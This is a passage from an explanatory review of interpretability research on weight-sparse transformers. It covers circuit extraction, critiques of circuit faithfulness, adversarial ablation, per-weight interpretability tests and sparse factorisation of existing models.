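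Afterwards, the software adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. It also rescales and shifts the circuit's output scores, though the team is not sure this step is justified in general. This search found far smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest attributions did.

The team compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code equally well. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges, partly because almost every possible connection in a dense model has a nonzero weight and so counts as an edge. The team tested whether the circuits were necessary by ablating only their nodes, which severely damaged performance on the tasks.

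### Two circuits small enough to read

The researchers then studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks that looked simple, so these circuits are probably easier to read than most.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP block computes two numbers at the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer attends to the opening mark, because the first number is high there, and copies the second number to the end of the string. The copied number makes the model favour the matching closing mark.

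In this account, the last token searches in the same way whatever the text. To check this, the team held the head's query, the number that controls the search, constant across all the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query, so the simplification is good but not exact. The circuit's four central parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses only 9 of them, so the same parts may have other functions on other text.

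The circuit for closing lists determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects every opening bracket, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and writes the average to one channel. A second attention head responds only if the average is above a threshold, and the model then closes two brackets. The invented numbers below use a threshold of 0.18 to show the weakness of this method.

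| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | 1 (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 2 (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | 1 (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit, and the full, unpruned model made them. This is good evidence that the circuit is a faithful explanation, because the predictions held on inputs unlike those used to find it.

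The failure on long lists also appeared in dense models of similar ability. Those models may average brackets too, or long lists may be hard for small models in general, in which case many other explanations would have predicted the same failure. Two results provide more specific evidence for this circuit. The mistakes on long lists closely followed the activation of the channel that holds the average, and a stray bracket in a comment should affect only a model that counts it.

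The drawing of this circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is also simplified. The team removed some parts that seemed to duplicate others and scaled up the remaining ones to compensate. Replacing one apparent duplicate with a multiple of the part they kept raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting the duplicate, so the two parts were mostly redundant.

Gao and colleagues say their circuits do not meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing. That standard requires an irrelevant node's activation to be replaceable with its value on any other training text, not just with its average, as in mean ablation. It also requires activations that have the same meaning under the explanation to be interchangeable. In early experiments, the first requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They still defend mean ablation as a reasonable test, arguing that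 pushing a model into unusual states should harm its performance far more often than help it.

### Readable circuits that the model does not use

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori tested how far to trust such circuits and mostly replicated the finding that sparse models have smaller ones. The replication used three sparse models and one dense model, all with two layers and trained on simple stories, and measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks that involve choosing a pronoun. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

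Drori then searched for a circuit for a rule the model does not follow. In the real task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size carries some information. But someone who saw only the 30-node circuit could not tell that the model never follows the nonsense rule.

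Circuits for the real tasks could be wrong too. In the original model, one attention head attended mainly to the person's name when choosing the pronoun. The circuit kept none of the nodes that direct this head's attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the nodes the head copied from were active almost only on names. A reader of the circuit would miss the step in which the model finds the name.

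Some nodes even played different roles in the circuit and the full model. One was active on female names in the circuit but on male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from other sentences in the circuit but not in the full model. Labels for these nodes based on the circuit would therefore be wrong for the full model. Similarly, in pruned image classifiers, neurons that were originally silent became active once others were removed.

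Like the bracket experiment, the last experiment tested predictions on new inputs. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A model could get all of these right by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of the different-gender sentences and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first name.

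Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of them gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender, which means they implemented the opposite-gender rule. These circuits were accurate on the sentences used to find them but wrongly predicted the model's behavior when the names had the same gender.

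### How normalisation helps a small circuit

Part of the problem is that normalisation amplifies the nodes left after ablation, which Zhang's LayerNorm clamp prevents in vision transformers. In the simplest kind of normalisation, each of the n activations becomes

$$\hat{x}_i=\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j^2}}$$

The denominator measures the typical size of all the activations together.

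Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.2 to the evidence for "he", for a total of 10. Dividing by a typical size of 5 gives normalised evidence of 2. A circuit that keeps only five of these nodes has a total of 1, but if ablating everything else reduces the typical size to 0.5, the normalised evidence is still 2. The five nodes appear sufficient even though they provided only a tenth of the evidence in the full model.

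Drori confirmed that activations shrank after pruning and that the final normalisation step amplified them more. Holding every normalisation denominator at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger at the same loss. With a fixed denominator of 5, the five nodes in the example provide evidence of only 0.2, so the search would have to keep more nodes.

Fixing the denominators did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In a larger model, circuits found this way agreed better with the model on same-gender sentences, but in a smaller one they agreed less. Drori tuned the search settings once for each model, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected all 100 runs.

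### What the critique covers

Drori replaced ablated activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits in his models, though a commenter on the post had generally found that it gave larger ones. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, even though matching a pronoun to a name would have taken about 100 nodes. Drori's models were also small, the largest with 1.4 million nonzero weights, and the tasks used stories instead of code.

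Drori did not test the string or bracket circuits, so the experiments don't show that those circuits are wrong. Drori says the results count against the pruning algorithm, not against sparse training. But Gao and colleagues used that algorithm to measure the 16-fold reduction, so the distinction matters less there. If a more reliable search found circuits with many more nodes in sparse models but only a few more in dense ones, the sparse models' advantage would shrink. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a search that also rewards faithfulness.

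Other comments questioned how surprising the results were. Drori had cited earlier work in which masks made image models with random weights perform well. One commenter replied that anyone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but this doesn't prove that we can learn nothing about a real screw's purpose by examining it. This is a fair point about circuits in general, but it also explains why a researcher who finds a circuit still has to show that the model uses it.

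Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, reached a similar conclusion with larger models trained to write steps of mathematical proofs. They compared circuits from a dense model with circuits from a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but far fewer when ties were broken at random. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

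One causal test was more encouraging. It targeted nodes in a sparse model that appeared in circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these nodes made the model worse at combined proofs but largely preserved its accuracy on single-rule proofs. The nodes therefore had the specific effect one would expect from the circuits, even though the exact list of connections was unreliable.

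### Ablating the worst possible subset

Another commenter, who worked on a related method, proposed a stricter test. A circuit search removes all the discarded nodes together, so it can discard nodes that matter a great deal as long as their effects cancel out. The commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate and which to leave running. If D is the set of discarded nodes, the circuit's score becomes

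$$\max_{S\subseteq D}\ \mathcal{L}(\text{model with only } S \text{ ablated})$$

A faithful circuit should do well whichever subset the adversary picks. This requirement makes amplification by normalisation less useful, because the circuit must also work when many discarded nodes are still running and activations are their usual size.

For example, the full four-neuron network from the section on pathways outputs 2 through A and D, while C is inactive.

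| Neurons kept | Output with both others ablated | Output furthest from 2 for any subset |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 0 (only D ablated) |

The adversary exposes B and C by ablating D but leaving A in place, because A then keeps C switched off.

The test still measures only sufficiency. An explanation that names only one input passes in the earlier example, where the output equals the larger of two equal inputs. The commenter also warned that an unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. To limit this, the commenter's team makes the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs.

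Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used adversarial ablation to break up the weights of an ordinary four-layer language model. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}$$

Training favours a set of pieces in which only a few are needed on any input and the rest can be ablated in any combination. The result had about 10,000 pieces in use across the model, with about 205 needed at a typical token.

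In one case study, the model reads "< u , v" and gives ">" a probability of 0.547 as the next token. An ordinary search found a 14-piece circuit that explained this prediction, while an adversarial search needed 158 pieces. The 14-piece circuit failed completely under adversarial testing, although it identified some of the main steps.

The researchers then checked which kind of ablation to believe by removing the output pieces of one early attention layer. In the original model, this lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. In the 158-piece circuit, the probability stayed close to 1 under ordinary ablation but fell to 0.021 under adversarial ablation, so only the adversarial test correctly predicted that the layer mattered. The more faithful account is also about eleven times longer and covers a single token.

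The outcome depends on how many optimisation steps the adversary takes. The KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the ablated model's was 0.83 with 20 steps and 25 with 160. The search that found the 158 pieces used an adversary with only four steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, so anyone claiming that a circuit survives adversarial ablation needs to state how strong the adversary was.

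### What a single weight is for

A researcher can remove one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this in Gao's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and the dense Pythia-70M. They looked at when a weight matters across all kinds of training text, whereas a circuit describes what a weight does in one task.

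For each sampled weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule f, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If E₀ is the normal prediction error, E∅ the error without the weight and E_f the error with the weight restored only where the rule applies, then

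$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{E_f-E_0}{E_\varnothing-E_0}$$

The inverse is calculated in the same way as the recovery, but with the weight restored only where the rule does not apply. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. If removing a weight adds 0.0010 to the error, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that added error to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule does not apply reduces the added error to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half the text.

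| Model | Passed on one new text sample | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the same study, gives figures that match the easier test: 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The stricter test lowers all the figures but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

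This study tests legibility and one part of faithfulness together, because a rule has to be short and also predict where an intervention on the original model will have an effect. Each intervention removes only one weight, so the model stays close to its normal state, and the large-scale cancellation and amplification that Drori worried about are unlikely. But the rule predicts only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight computes. Removing weights one at a time can also miss weights that compensate for one another.

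Even by the easier test, most nonzero weights in the sparse models had no adequate rule. Some may have a clear role that the rules could not express, since few rules used tokens more than two or three positions away and none depended on something like whether a string was still open. Weights with larger effects passed more often, and roughly a quarter of them passed the stricter test in the sparse models. The study also found that one neuron that seemed to detect numbers had separate input weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, a detail hidden by a single label for the neuron.

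### Applying sparse connections to an existing model

Most people want to explain a model that already exists. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These results show that the translated change influences the dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit to close strings.

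Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, leave out the second model. They approximate an existing weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones:

$$W\approx AB,\qquad hW\approx\sum_i (hA_{:,i})\,B_{i,:}$$

The input to W is h. Each unit i reads a few entries of h through one column of A and writes to a few outputs through one row of B. The software fits A and B to reproduce W's outputs on a small sample of text. Researchers can then rank the units by attribution and run the usual tests on a short list of them.

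Yan and colleagues tested both sufficiency and necessity with mean ablation. After replacing one matrix in GPT-2 Small, they needed fewer connections than with transcoders to reach the same scores on four tasks. They found the same pattern in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Exact factorisations with dense matrices also needed more connections, which suggests that factorising alone does not explain the advantage. But part of the advantage comes from how connections are counted, because a dense unit in the GPT-2 matrix adds 3,840 connections to the count even if most of them matter little.

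They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and finetuned the nonzero values. The resulting model predicted text about as well as one they had trained with sparse weights from the start, and needed under 1% as much training text. In the model trained with sparse weights from the start, ablating the circuits for two of the four tasks did little harm or improved performance. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' necessity results, but only about 68% of that model's weights were zero, and it may not have learned those two tasks well.

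Yan and colleagues compare each circuit's performance with that of the factorised model, which only approximates the original, so these tests mainly measure faithfulness to the replacement. They acknowledge that different factorisations could give different circuits. The number of connections is a rough guide to legibility. They checked more directly what units respond to in only six cases, and four seemed to involve numbers or quantities in a circuit for comparing years.

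One experiment did change the original weights, using the direction that a single unit reads. On the prompt "The opposite of up is", the edit raised the odds of "down" over "left" by about 24% and hardly affected seven unrelated prompts. For a similar gain, it had fewer side effects than an edit based on a random unit or a light form of finetuning. An edit built directly from the model's activation on that prompt did better, so the unit's direction was useful but not the best.
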